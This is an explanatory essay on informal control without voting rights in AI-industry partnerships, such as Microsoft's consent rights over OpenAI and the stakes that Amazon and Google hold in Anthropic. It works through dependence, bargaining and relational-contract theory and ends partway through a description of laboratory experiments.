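# Informal control without formal authority in technology partnerships

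## What control without votes means

Informal control is influence over a firm's decisions that does not come from votes or board seats. Suppliers, lenders, investors, large customers and key employees can all have some. Microsoft, for example, had no seat on OpenAI's board, and Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate development executive, said in a deposition that it had "zero voting rights" in OpenAI. Yet GeekWire reported from court filings that when OpenAI set out in 2025 to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit), it needed Microsoft's approval.

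### Votes, consent rights and leverage

Formal authority, the legal right to decide, usually comes from votes and board seats. A party with enough votes can get things done as well as stop them, because votes elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. Investors don't always get votes for their money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the stock market listing of the company that develops the Claude models, shows how far economic stakes and votes can be separated. A trust with no economic stake elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. Holders of Class N shares, who are "primarily strategic business partners", have the same economic rights as ordinary shareholders but no votes except where the law requires them. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts their stakes at 14.6% and 13.4% of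 the company.

A consent right is a contract clause that requires one party to get the other's approval for certain decisions. Microsoft acquired one with its first investment in OpenAI, $1 billion in 2019. An OpenAI memo from that June lists the "Major Decisions" it covered, including changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Each needed approval from limited partners (the outside investors) who together had contributed a majority of the limited partners' capital. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could block any decision on the list by itself. Its share reached 98% at one point, as Wetter acknowledged at a May 2026 trial covered by GeekWire.

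Consent rights are a borderline case. They are formal because a court would enforce them, and the one here involved a count of partners, so "zero voting rights" needs some qualifying. But the holder can only refuse listed actions. It cannot propose a restructuring, choose a chief executive or set a budget.

Consent rights count as informal control because the holder can get something in return for not refusing. In 2025 a financing round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing its restructuring by the end of the year, so a long dispute with Microsoft could have put that funding at risk. OpenAI had already told the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's merger regulator, in October 2024 that Microsoft had an incentive to use its position over the restructuring to gain influence on another matter, which the regulator redacted. The CMA wrote that the right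 itself was an ordinary protection for a financial investor, but that the way Microsoft may have used it was consistent with a high degree of influence.

Leverage is influence over a decision without any legal right over it. A bank can keep its money and a customer can shop elsewhere, but neither has a legal say in how the other firm runs itself. In 2022, according to the deposition of Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, the goal that people inside the company cited most was $100 million in revenue. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told employees that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, needed to see that figure to justify their next investment, of as much as $10 billion. OpenAI expanded its sales effort. This evidence is indirect, since it comes from Murati's notes of what Altman said the Microsoft executives had said,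 and a chief executive may find it convenient to attribute a hard target to an investor.

The same leverage can also be put in writing. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. This gives Google leverage but no consent right. Anthropic needs nobody's approval for its prices or products, but it may not receive the money.

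The extent of a firm's influence is separate from its source. UK merger law distinguishes material influence, the ability to influence a firm's policy without being able to determine it, from de facto control, the ability to determine that policy without a controlling shareholding. A supplier that persuades a customer to delay a product by a month has influenced a decision, while one that picks the launch date whatever the customer's managers want has determined it. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) classes vetoes as influence rather than control, and CMA officials add that no "bright line" separates the two and that each comes in degrees.

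The CMA found that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but not control, largely because OpenAI had done things that were not in Microsoft's interests, such as finding other investors and suppliers. That is a sensible test, since a firm under another's control should seldom act against it. Nadella made a similar distinction when he told jurors that Microsoft had broad access to OpenAI's technology without operational control, as RCPmag reported. He had spoken more grandly during OpenAI's leadership crisis of November 2023, when he told a magazine, "We are below them, above them, around them", as quoted by American Bazaar. He testified that he had wanted to reassure customers.

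Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI and Microsoft over OpenAI's turn to profit, and his lawyers argued that the approval rights amounted to control. The jury found that he had sued too late and did not rule on the merits, according to Goldman (2026) in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

### Dependency, reputation and exit

A party without votes gets its way through three main channels. Economists have modeled them formally, but everyday cases are enough to show how they work.

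Dependency is a firm's need for something another party supplies, and it grows as alternatives become fewer. A jam maker that sells four-fifths of its jars through one supermarket chain will change the label when the chain's buyer asks, although the chain owns none of the business. Dependency can change quickly. OpenAI ran its early research on Amazon's cloud, moved to Microsoft's in 2016, and in 2017 took a large project to Google after Microsoft's executives balked at the cost. A supplier has little influence over a customer that can move so easily. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to buy cloud computing exclusively from Microsoft, its need for computing grew, and the CMA later found that control over this supply let Microsoft put significant pressure on it.

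Reputation works through what the other party will think and tell others. A small builder who gets most jobs through one architect's recommendations will redo a poorly finished staircase for free, even where the contract does not require it, to protect the next recommendation. Microsoft's executives felt similar pressure in 2018, when OpenAI, the much smaller party, wanted a bigger deal. Scott warned colleagues that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and criticize Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, on the way out. He wrote that he would like to have OpenAI as a promoter, but was not sure that this alone was worth the price. The fear of bad publicity was not enough by itself, and Microsoft invested the following year, after Scott had grown alarmed at Google's lead in AI.

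A credible exit threat is a threat to leave that the other side believes, because leaving would benefit the party making it or because that party has prepared to leave. A head chef who wants control over the menu has more leverage with a signed offer from another restaurant. The offer is the chef's outside option, meaning what a party would get if it left. Without a good outside option, the other side has little reason to believe the threat. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, most of the company's staff threatened to resign and join Microsoft unless the board reinstated him, and Microsoft said publicly that it would hire any of them who came.

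The channels overlap. The chef's threat works only because the restaurant depends on the chef, so one party's exit threat often reflects the other party's dependency. But dependency can change a firm's behavior without anyone saying anything, whereas an exit threat works only if the other side believes the party intends to leave, and reputation usually needs an audience.

### Alliances and what AI developers need from them

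A strategic alliance is an agreement in which two firms combine some of their resources for a purpose while each keeps its own owners and board. It may include a shareholding or consist only of contracts. After a merger, a single board can settle a dispute by giving an order. Allies have no one with that authority, so they have to bargain over much of what a merged firm could decide by order.

Technology firms often prefer this looser arrangement, partly because nobody knows which technology will work. Microsoft could begin with $1 billion and an option on a second billion, then add more as results came in. Nadella testified, in another session reported by GeekWire, that the return could just as easily have been zero. Researchers can also resign after a firm buys their company, and some companies are not for sale. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, for example, and the nonprofit's board was supposed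 to protect its mission.

Bill Gates wanted Microsoft to develop AI on its own. Scott argued against this in his appendix to the 2019 memo requesting board approval for the deal, writing that the company had "gaps in experience and talent" that would make its own programme "time-consuming and risky". He also wanted a customer demanding enough to show Microsoft what Azure lacked.

The technology commentator Siegler (2026) gives a less flattering explanation in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, arguing that the big firms' stakes in AI developers stop short of control only because control would raise red flags. Regulation surely influences these choices, but stopping short of control does not rule out review in the UK, where the CMA can also examine deals that confer only material influence.

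Developers enter alliances for money, compute, distribution and staff, and money pays for most of the rest. The CMA noted that a developer may depend so heavily on an investor that the investor can influence or even control its policy without any governance rights. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon held $42.2 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes and $32 billion of its nonvoting preferred stock, at paper values from early that year. When Anthropic went public in November, seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought about $26 billion more in nonvoting Class N shares, as Anthropic (2026) announced.

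Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Ordinary processors cannot do this work at the scale required, and a handful of firms supply most of the suitable hardware. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's prospectus.

Developers reach paying customers through distribution. Big companies already buy their computing from a cloud provider, so a place in that provider's catalogue is valuable to a developer. Amazon, for example, sells Claude to its business customers through a service called Bedrock.

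Unlike the other needs, labor comes from individuals, and rival developers compete hard to hire the same people. Rijo noted that Anthropic created a class of employee shares that holders lose if they join a competitor. Those shares carry limited votes and no claim on profits, so losing them would hardly stop anyone with a good offer.

Often a single partner meets several of these needs. Amazon provides Anthropic with money, compute and distribution. Broadcom leases Anthropic computing equipment and has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion towards the rent, at 9% interest, or 13% during a "Breach Period" under the agreement. Anthropic can never draw the loan as cash. Broadcom then bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. A developer that breaks with such a partner has to replace a supplier, a lender and perhaps a distributor at once.

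The partner is financially exposed too. Wetter put Microsoft's total spending related to OpenAI at "upwards of $100 billion", and Anthropic has promised to spend more than that on Amazon's chips and cloud over a decade. A supplier with so much money at stake in one customer has reason to be cautious about pressuring it.

### Influence that leaves no record

At the 2026 trial Wetter said that Microsoft had never rejected an approval request from OpenAI. That could be true whether the approval rights hardly mattered or mattered a great deal, because a firm that knows what its partner will refuse has little reason to ask. Suppose a developer has ten projects in mind and can tell that its main supplier would block three. It submits only the other seven, and the supplier approves them all. There would be no rejections on record, although the supplier had in effect blocked three projects.

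The CMA's officials, who could read internal documents, found hints of this. Early in 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about collaborating with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the company built its own product on OpenAI's public interface. In late 2024 OpenAI decided not to pursue something else, which the regulator redacted. The published decision records no veto in either case, and firms drop projects for many reasons. When Apple proposed putting ChatGPT into its devices, however, Microsoft seems to have been content, and that deal went ahead.

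This difficulty distorts the evidence. Open refusals and public quarrels tend to occur when somebody has misjudged the other side, so a collection of famous disputes will contain many miscalculations and few cases in which both sides understood the pressure and avoided an open dispute. The difficulty also makes hidden influence too easy to allege, because people can treat the absence of evidence as support for the allegation. Zinner points out that the contractual rights of Anthropic's suppliers do not show that the suppliers have used those rights to press the company.

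Internal messages and abandoned drafts can help show informal control where a court or regulator can compel firms to produce them, though the OpenAI filings that GeekWire read were exhibits chosen to support Musk's case. Another method is to watch what a firm does after a constraint ends. The 2025 restructuring ended Microsoft's right of first refusal over OpenAI's new cloud business, and six days after the restructuring closed, OpenAI signed a $38 billion deal with Amazon. The speed suggests that Microsoft's right had been holding OpenAI back, but OpenAI's need for compute was growing so fast that it might have looked for a second supplier anyway.

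## Economic theory of dependence, exit and reputation

An absence of vetoes is weak evidence about whether one party influenced the other, so it helps to work out from their circumstances who could have put pressure on whom. Sociologists and economists have modeled this in terms of how badly one party needs the other, what each could earn elsewhere, who knows more about a decision, or how much the two expect to gain from future dealings. These models can give different answers about the same partnership.

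### Dependence and hold-up

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling anyone powerful without naming whom the power is over. A person can dominate one neighbor and defer to another, so Emerson, a sociologist, treated power as a property of a relationship. In his definition, A depends on B more when A badly wants something that B can give or withhold, and less when A can get it elsewhere at a reasonable cost. He left open how the two factors combine, which he thought was a matter for experiment. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and Emerson set it equal to B's dependence on A:

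Power of A over B = dependence of B on A

Power of B over A = dependence of A on B

This power exists even when A does not use it. It becomes visible only when A asks for something that B does not want to give, so a partnership without quarrels may still be very unequal. It also extends beyond the thing B needs from A. In Emerson's example, a person who depends on another for love and respect follows the other into crime. Likewise, a developer that needs a supplier's data centers may give way to the supplier over a product launch or a rival investor.

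Because both equations hold at once, two partners can have a lot of power over each other. Emerson measured the imbalance in a relationship by the difference between the two powers, and its closeness by the average of the two dependencies. Microsoft and OpenAI each had much to lose from a break, whichever of them had more power.

A newcomer can change the balance of power between two parties. Emerson imagined two children, each the other's only playmate, who take turns choosing games. A third child then befriends only one of them. The child with two playmates now needs the old one less and starts to get her way more often, even if neither child understands why. Similarly, a cloud provider loses influence over its largest customer when that customer also signs with a competitor.

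Emerson thought that unequal relationships were unstable, because an advantage tempts its holder to use it. Dependence has two ingredients on each side, so the weaker party has exactly four ways to reduce the imbalance. The jam maker that relies on one supermarket chain could:

- care less about what the chain offers, for instance by settling for a smaller business;
- find other shops;
- make the chain want the relationship more, which in Emerson's account people usually do by granting status, since prestige is cheap to give and many recipients value it highly;
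- deny the chain its alternatives, by joining with other jam makers so that the chain has to deal with all of them together. Emerson saw trade unions as a case of this.

He distinguished these from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party makes compliance less painful. If the jam maker buys a machine that changes labels in an hour, the next label change will cost less, but the jam maker will need the chain as much as before and be no better able to refuse a harder demand. OpenAI's search for other investors and suppliers, by contrast, did reduce its dependence on Microsoft.

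The equation becomes circular if a researcher infers a firm's dependence from the fact that it gave in, then uses that dependence to explain why it gave in. A test has to measure need and alternatives separately from compliance, as Emerson did in experiments on conformity in groups.

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied similar reasoning to whole organizations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the main text of resource dependence theory. A resource gives outsiders power over an organization when the organization cannot do without it, the outsiders decide who gets it, and few others could supply it. The organization is also more likely to comply when the outsiders can see whether it has done so. Much of the book covers what managers do to reduce this power, including mergers, joint ventures, lobbying and inviting outsiders onto the board. Some of these remedies have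 drawbacks. For example, a firm that gives its main supplier a board seat to secure its supplies also gives that supplier a vote on the firm's decisions.

Sometimes the dependence comes from the deal itself. Hold-up means demanding better terms from a partner who has already made a sunk investment specific to the relationship. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian gave the standard illustration in 1978. A printer buys a press to serve a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 for the press and $1,500 to run it. The next-best publisher would pay only $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can cut the price by almost $2,000 a day, to just over $3,500. The printer will accept, because the $2,000 left after running costs is more than the $1,000 a day the press would bring if moved elsewhere. Without a long contract or some other protection,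 a printer who foresees this will not buy the press, and the publisher will have to buy it instead.

A cloud provider that builds data centers to one developer's specification risks the developer demanding better terms once the data centers are built, because they are worth less to other customers. A developer that has written its software for one provider's chips runs the same risk with that provider.

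Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1986, and Hart and John Moore in 1990, turned this problem into a theory of ownership. *Theory of firm scope* (Hart and Holmstrom, 2002) describes the theory as starting from the fact that contracts are incomplete. No contract covers every situation, and the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open. The owner keeps the asset if talks fail, so ownership strengthens the owner's position in every later negotiation, which affects who is willing to invest.

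Suppose a firm can spend 30 to adapt its software to a partner's machines, which would raise their joint earnings by 50. The adapted software is worthless without the machines, so the firm expects to get half of the 50, or 25, by bargaining. That is less than the 30 it would spend, so it doesn't invest. If the firm owned the machines, it could earn 20 from the adapted software without the partner. It would then expect to get that 20 plus half of the remaining 30, or 35 in total, and the investment would be profitable. Property-rights theory therefore implies that the party whose investment matters most should own the asset.

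Rajan and Zingales (1998), in *Power in a Theory of the Firm*, argued that controlling access to a critical resource, meaning the opportunity to use it or work with it, can work better than allocating ownership. A head chef with access to a restaurant's kitchen, recipes and suppliers can become very hard to replace without owning any of them, but only by putting in the work. Power from access therefore depends more on making the right investment than power from ownership does, because an owner who invests nothing can still sell the asset. Ownership can also discourage specialization, because tailoring an asset to one partner lowers the price the owner could get from anyone else. It can even be best for an outsider to own the asset while the people who work with it specialize.

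On this account, the license to OpenAI's technology gave Microsoft influence only to the extent that Microsoft's engineers made use of it. A firm that had the same license but built nothing with it would have had little to threaten OpenAI with.

### Exit and outside options

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people disappointed by an organization can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Managers listen to complaints more closely when they think the person complaining might leave. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most about quality go first, and the organization loses its best critics. Hirschman had seen this in Nigeria, where the railway customers who would otherwise have complained had switched to trucks. He wrote little in the book about how much a threat to leave is worth, and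 explaining that requires a theory of bargaining.

In the model that most economists use, published by Ariel Rubinstein in 1982, two parties take turns proposing how to divide a sum. Whoever refuses an offer makes the next one, after a delay that costs both sides something. The cost depends on a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one dollar received a period later. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, explain that the model admits only threats a party would actually carry out when the time came. An opponent can dismiss a "final offer" as "mere bombast" unless walking away would then be in the threatening party's interest. Under these rules the two sides agree at once, and the party that proposes first gets the share

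(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

where δ₁ is its own discount factor and δ₂ the other side's. If both are 0.9, the first proposer gets 53%. If the other side's falls to 0.8, perhaps because it is running out of cash, the first proposer gets 71%. When both are equally patient and offers follow each other quickly, the advantage of going first disappears and they split the sum evenly.

Suppose a supplier and a developer can earn 100 together. Without the other, the supplier could earn 20 and the developer 10. How these alternatives affect the deal depends on when the firms can collect the money.

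Suppose a supplier and a developer are bargaining over how to divide 100, and without a deal the supplier can earn 20 and the developer 10. If they earn these amounts while still bargaining, each firm gets its own amount plus half of what is left over, so the supplier receives 20 + (100 − 20 − 10)/2 = 55 and the developer 45. If a firm can earn its amount only by leaving for good, they split the 100 equally, because neither would give up 50 to get 20 or 10. If the developer's amount rises to 60, the developer receives 70 in the first case and 60 in the second.

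| What the developer could earn without the supplier | Split (supplier to developer) if the sums come in during a stalemate | Split if the firms must leave for good to get them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 to 45 | 50 to 50 |
| 60 | 30 to 70 | 40 to 60 |

Under the outside option principle, which Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky worked out in 1986, an alternative that a party can take only by leaving has no effect unless it is better than the deal that party would get anyway. If it is better, the other side has to match it but need not offer more.

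The two columns differ because of what happens after a firm refuses an offer. The more a firm earns during a stalemate, the less it loses by refusing. Each extra dollar of that income therefore improves its terms, even when the total is far below what the deal would bring. Income available only by leaving does not help a firm while it is still bargaining. The supplier knows that a developer sure of 50 from the deal will not leave for 10 or 40, so it has no reason to offer more. If the developer can get 60 elsewhere, it would leave rather than accept 50, so the supplier offers 60, but no more, because the developer has no better threat.

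Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, a graduate lecture, derives the rule in the middle column from a different situation, in which an event outside the parties' control might end the talks. The alternatives then count even though neither firm would choose them, because either may be forced to take them. Usually the parties face both this risk and ordinary impatience, and Binmore and colleagues give a formula for the mixture. Each party's alternative is multiplied by λ/(λ + ρ), where λ is the rate at which talks might collapse and ρ is the rate at which the party discounts the future. If the two rates are equal, the supplier's 20 counts as 10 and the developer's 10 as 5, and the split is 52.5 to 47.5.

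A strike fits the stalemate rule, because workers may have strike pay and the employer may have stock to sell while they negotiate. The same rule fits a developer that already runs part of its work on a second cloud and can shift more there during a dispute, or a supplier that can rent its idle chips to others by the month. The leaving rule fits a chef with an offer from another restaurant, or a developer that would have to move everything to a new provider. Talks that a regulator or an expiring loan could end at any time belong with Osborne's case.

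While OpenAI's exclusive agreement with Microsoft lasted, OpenAI could accept a rival's offer only by breaking with Microsoft. Under the outside option principle, such an offer affects OpenAI's terms with Microsoft only if it is better than the whole relationship. A customer free to buy from several providers can use a second supplier to get better terms from the first, even if the second is much worse.

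Emerson's definition has no such threshold, since any improvement in a party's alternatives makes it less dependent. If a developer's next-best offer rises from 10 to 40, Emerson would expect the supplier's power over the developer to weaken, but under the outside option principle the terms should not change.

These models describe how firms divide money, but a firm can also use its bargaining strength to gain informal control, by accepting less money in exchange for a decision it wants from its partner. A supplier that could insist on 55 might accept 52 if the developer delays a competing product, provided the delay is worth more than 3 to the supplier and costs the developer less than 3.

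The outside option principle performed well in the laboratory test reported in *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989), but it is sensitive to how the bargaining is modelled. It assumes that a party can leave only after rejecting an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. Avner Shaked studied markets in which traders make binding deals quickly by telephone and a party can walk away as soon as the other refuses its offer. His model has several possible outcomes, and the other side believes a "final offer" in only some of them. Binmore and colleagues also found it worrying that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options with a somewhat different model.

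An alternative can even hurt the party that has it. In *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Wickelgren considered a seller who does not know how much a buyer values the goods. A buyer who values them little can show it by taking a long time to answer. But if the seller can end the talks and sell on the open market, delay becomes harder to use as a signal. It is then no longer certain that buyers who value the goods highly will accept the seller's price at once, and the seller ends up with less.

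With three or more parties, the model has no single solution, because any division of the money can be a stable outcome if everyone is patient enough. This limits its use in analyzing negotiations such as the one over OpenAI's restructuring, in which both Microsoft and SoftBank had a stake.

### Information and real authority

Dependence and exit explain why the holder of a right might give way under pressure, but the holder may also give way without pressure because someone else knows more. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define real authority as effective control over decisions, whoever has the right to make them. They observe that shareholders have little control over the board, that top executives may sway the board, and that executives often approve whatever the divisions propose.

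In their model, a boss and a subordinate can carry out at most one project. At first, neither can tell the projects apart. Some would be very bad for one or the other, so a person who has learned nothing about them will not choose at random. The boss's favorite project would bring her a profit of B, and the subordinate's would bring him a private benefit of b, such as experience or prestige. If his favorite goes ahead, she gets on average a fraction α of B, and if hers goes ahead, he gets on average a fraction β of b. The closer α and β are to 1, the more the boss's and subordinate's interests align.

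Both can investigate. The boss learns what every project would bring with probability E, at a cost g_P(E), and the subordinate with probability e, at a cost g_A(e). Each extra bit of effort costs more than the last. A boss who has learned the facts picks her favorite. A boss who has not accepts the subordinate's proposal, if he has one, because αB is better than nothing. Her expected gain is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

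and his is

Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e).

Each of them stops investigating at the point where a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in. Writing g′ for the cost of that last bit of effort, the two conditions are

(1 − αe)B = g_P′(E)

(1 − E)b = g_A′(e).

The boss investigates more when she has more at stake, and less when the subordinate works hard and shares her aims. The subordinate works harder when he cares more about the result, and less hard when the boss is likely to overrule him.

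Suppose the boss is informed with probability 0.3 and the subordinate with probability 0.8. The boss makes her own choice 30% of the time. The subordinate's proposal prevails when he is informed and she is not, which has probability 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. In the remaining 14% of cases, neither is informed and nothing happens. The subordinate therefore gets his way almost twice as often as the boss, although only she has the right to decide.

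The right to decide makes little difference here. If only one of them knows the facts, that person's preferred project goes ahead whoever holds the right. The right affects the outcome only when both are informed and want different projects. With these numbers, and the effort of each unchanged, both are informed 24% of the time.

A boss can gain control by investigating more, but her subordinate will then investigate less. If she raises her probability of being informed from 0.3 to 0.5, his expected reward for investigating falls from 0.7b to 0.5b. If his costs rise with the square of his effort, his own probability of being informed drops from 0.8 to about 0.57, and his proposals now prevail 29% of the time. Nothing happens 21% of the time, up from 14%. With B at 100 and α at 0.6, her expected gain before costs rises from 63.6 to about 67. It would have reached 74 if he had kept working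 as before, so his reduced effort offsets about two-thirds of the benefit of her extra attention.

Aghion and Tirole think a boss can benefit from having too much to do, because her subordinates know she cannot check everything and put in more work. Urgency also gives subordinates more real authority. When a product will soon be obsolete, the boss makes a quick check or none, and they note that directors who first look at an annual report when it arrives usually have to approve it. Several owners who share the profit may each leave the checking to the others. If the owners disagree, a subordinate may be able to play them off against each other, although giving each owner a veto can also leave the subordinate with less.

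The subordinate also decides how much to tell the boss. In the model, he gains from her being better informed only if β is greater than e, meaning that he would get more from her choice than he can expect from his own. With e at 0.8 and β at 0.6, he does better to keep quiet. A subordinate who is good at finding things out and whose aims differ somewhat from the boss's has the most reason to withhold what he learns.

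Aghion and Tirole wrote about hierarchies, such as boards and managers or thesis advisers and students, but little in their argument requires the subordinate to be an employee. A developer's board may have the right to choose between two data center designs while only the supplier's engineers know which will work. The supplier then has real authority without threatening anything. This requires the board to have some trust in the supplier, because an uninformed board would do better to refuse if the supplier's preferred design were on average bad for the developer.

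Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often proposals are overruled, then correcting for self-censorship, since people may withhold proposals they expect to be rejected. The same problem makes Microsoft's record of approvals hard to interpret. Aghion and Tirole also suggest looking at who benefits from decisions and whose favor others in the organization seek.

### Reputation and relational contracts

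Contracts work best for things the parties can measure. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) starts from the classic incentive model, in which a principal owns what an agent produces and pays a wage that depends on the amount. Partners often want things that are harder to put in a contract, such as early warning of a problem or restraint in using a veto. For these they may rely on a relational contract, an understanding that no court enforces but both sides keep because they value future dealings.

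In *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999), George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy asked when a boss can delegate decisions by promising not to interfere. They argued that formal authority stays with the boss because she can always overturn a subordinate's decisions, so the subordinate can decide only as long as she keeps her promise. The promise is easier to keep when she does not see the details, because a boss who can tell which proposals are bad for her is tempted to overrule them.

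A partner with a consent right can make the same kind of promise by informally agreeing to approve any reasonable request. Such an understanding is another possible reason Microsoft never rejected an OpenAI request.

Whether a promise lasts depends on a simple comparison. Let G be the one-time gain from breaking it, and S the surplus, meaning what the relationship brings in each period beyond what the promise-breaker would earn after a rupture. The promise can hold only if

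G ≤ δS + δ²S + δ³S + … = δS / (1 − δ).

If breaking the promise would bring a one-time gain of 30 and the relationship yields a surplus of 5 per period, the promise holds when the discount factor is above 6/7, or about 0.86. The future surplus is worth 45 at a discount factor of 0.9 but only 20 at 0.8.

The discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that the relationship will end. A perfectly patient firm that sees a one-in-five chance of the relationship ending each period has an effective discount factor of 0.8. Promises therefore become fragile when a partnership nears its end date or when one side seems about to be bought. They can also fail because the gain from breaking them has grown. A promise that held when the gain was 10 may not hold when it is 30, even if neither firm has become less honest.

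Better alternatives weaken promises too. If the promise-breaker could earn 2 more per period after the relationship ends, the surplus falls from 5 to 3, the future surplus is worth 27 at a discount factor of 0.9, and the promise fails. A developer that finds a second supplier gains bargaining power but may lose some favors that its first supplier did for the sake of future business.

Other people's reactions can make up for this. If five customers, each worth 5 per period, would stop trusting a supplier that cheated one of them, the supplier stands to lose 100 even at a discount factor of 0.8. This deters cheating only if the other customers hear about it and agree that it was cheating. Meeting the condition is also necessary for cooperation but does not guarantee it, since two firms that both expect bad faith will not start cooperating.

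Ownership affects the temptation to break informal promises, according to *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001). Suppose a customer promises, without a written contract, a bonus of 30 for an unusually good component that is worth 40 to the customer and 10 to anyone else. If the customer owns whatever the maker produces, as an employer does, it can keep the component and save 30 by not paying. If the maker is an independent firm, a customer that refuses the bonus still has to buy the component. They might settle on a price of 25, halfway between the two values, so breaking the promise would save only 5. A customer that values the future relationship at 20 would therefore break the promise as an owner but keep it with an independent firm.

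When the maker is independent, it is the one tempted to break the understanding. If a shortage makes the component worth 90 to the customer and 30 to others, the maker could get 60 by haggling, 30 more than under the understanding. A firm that buys its partner therefore gains formal authority but may lose cooperation that it used to get on trust.

*Relational Contracts in Strategic Alliances* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2002) draws on detailed discussions with practitioners, who talked more about spillovers than about hold-up. Spillovers are the effects of one partner's decisions on the other's remaining business. OpenAI's abandoned collaboration with a company that competed with a Microsoft product would be an example if OpenAI abandoned it because of Microsoft.

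### Ownership or access

The models disagree most seriously about whether power comes from owning things. Some economists hold what *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (Zingales, 2017) calls the neoclassical view, that a firm has no more power to command than anyone has in an ordinary market contract. In the best-known version, given by Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz in 1972, an employer who tells a secretary to type one letter rather than file another document is like a shopper who tells a grocer to sell tuna rather than bread, since all either can do about a refusal is take their business elsewhere. People who hold this view would expect orders to have no more force than requests where the other party can easily find another employer or customer.

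That argument is weakest where alternatives are poor, which is where property-rights theory begins. Supporters of the theory would look for cases in which only the ownership of an asset changes. Suppose a cloud provider sells a data center to a finance company and leases it back, keeping the same staff and customers. If power comes from ownership, the finance company should gain a say over whatever the lease doesn't specify, and the provider should become less willing to invest in improvements that only pay off in that building. If power comes from access, very little should change, because the same people still know how to run the data center.

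The effect of ownership also depends on the bargaining model. In the software example, owning the machines made an investment of 30 worthwhile because it gave the firm 20 to fall back on, but that calculation used the stalemate rule. If the firm could earn the 20 only by leaving, owning the machines would add nothing and the firm would still not invest, because it would get 25 anyway. Ownership gives a firm no power if it only lets the firm leave for less than it would get by staying, and evidence that ownership matters in one kind of negotiation does not carry over to the other. Hart and Holmstrom acknowledge extensions of the theory in which taking assets away from someone improves that person's incentives, for example because owners waste effort on strengthening their bargaining position.

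The best evidence on whether access gives a partner power would come from comparing two partners with the same rights to use a resource, only one of which has built anything on it. Rajan and Zingales would expect the one that did the work to have more influence. Ordinary partnerships rarely allow such a clean comparison, because the owner of a resource usually decides who may use it, so ownership and access go together. They separate when skilled employees leave. After a developer's researchers resign, it still owns its patents and trained models. If power comes from ownership, its suppliers and investors should treat it much as they did before. A rush to make terms with the researchers instead would show that power came from access.

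## Laboratory experiments on authority, exit and trust

A mass resignation is a poor test of a theory, because departing staff take inside information, friendships and press attention with them as well as their skills. In a laboratory, an economist can give one player the right to decide, or a better alternative, and change nothing else. If behavior then changes, the experiment shows that the mechanism operates in real people. It is much weaker evidence of how strong the mechanism is between firms, because most players are students who earn about as much as they would from a few hours of casual work, while firms have far more at stake, take legal advice and can spend months on a decision.

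### Bargaining with a way out

Binmore and colleagues tested the outside option principle in 1989 by having pairs of people take turns making offers on how to divide £7. Each refusal shrank the sum by a tenth. One player could also walk away with a fixed amount of £0, £2 or £4, depending on the game. Under the stalemate rule, that player would get £4.50 with the £2 alternative and £5.50 with the £4 one. Under the outside option principle, the £2 alternative should make no difference and the £4 one should bring exactly £4. The agreements fitted the outside option principle better.

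The theory did less well in a later experiment. *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) varied how fast the money lost value, whether a player had an outside option, how likely the talks were to end by chance, and who went first. Most of the exact predictions failed. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory implied, players with one seemed to expect this, and many pairs together earned less than they could have. Still, where the theory predicted a larger difference between two games, behavior tended to differ more.

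Outside options therefore seem to predict fairly well which way a bargain will shift, but they predict its terms poorly. A cloud provider may still meet more resistance than the models predict from a developer with no alternative, and the two may fail to reach a deal that would have benefited both.

### Who gets to decide

The bargaining models leave out whether people like being in charge for its own sake. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, studied this with a card game based on Aghion and Tirole's model of bosses and subordinates. A principal and an agent are shown 36 cards, 35 of them face down. One card is best for the principal and pays her 40 points, and another is best for the agent and pays him 40. The face-up card pays each of them 10, and the other 33 pay nothing. The principal starts with the right to choose a card and can hand it to the agent for that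 round. Each player then picks a probability of seeing all the cards face up, in steps of five percentage points. A 50% chance costs 6.25 points and certainty costs 25. The player without the right then recommends a card, and the player with it chooses.

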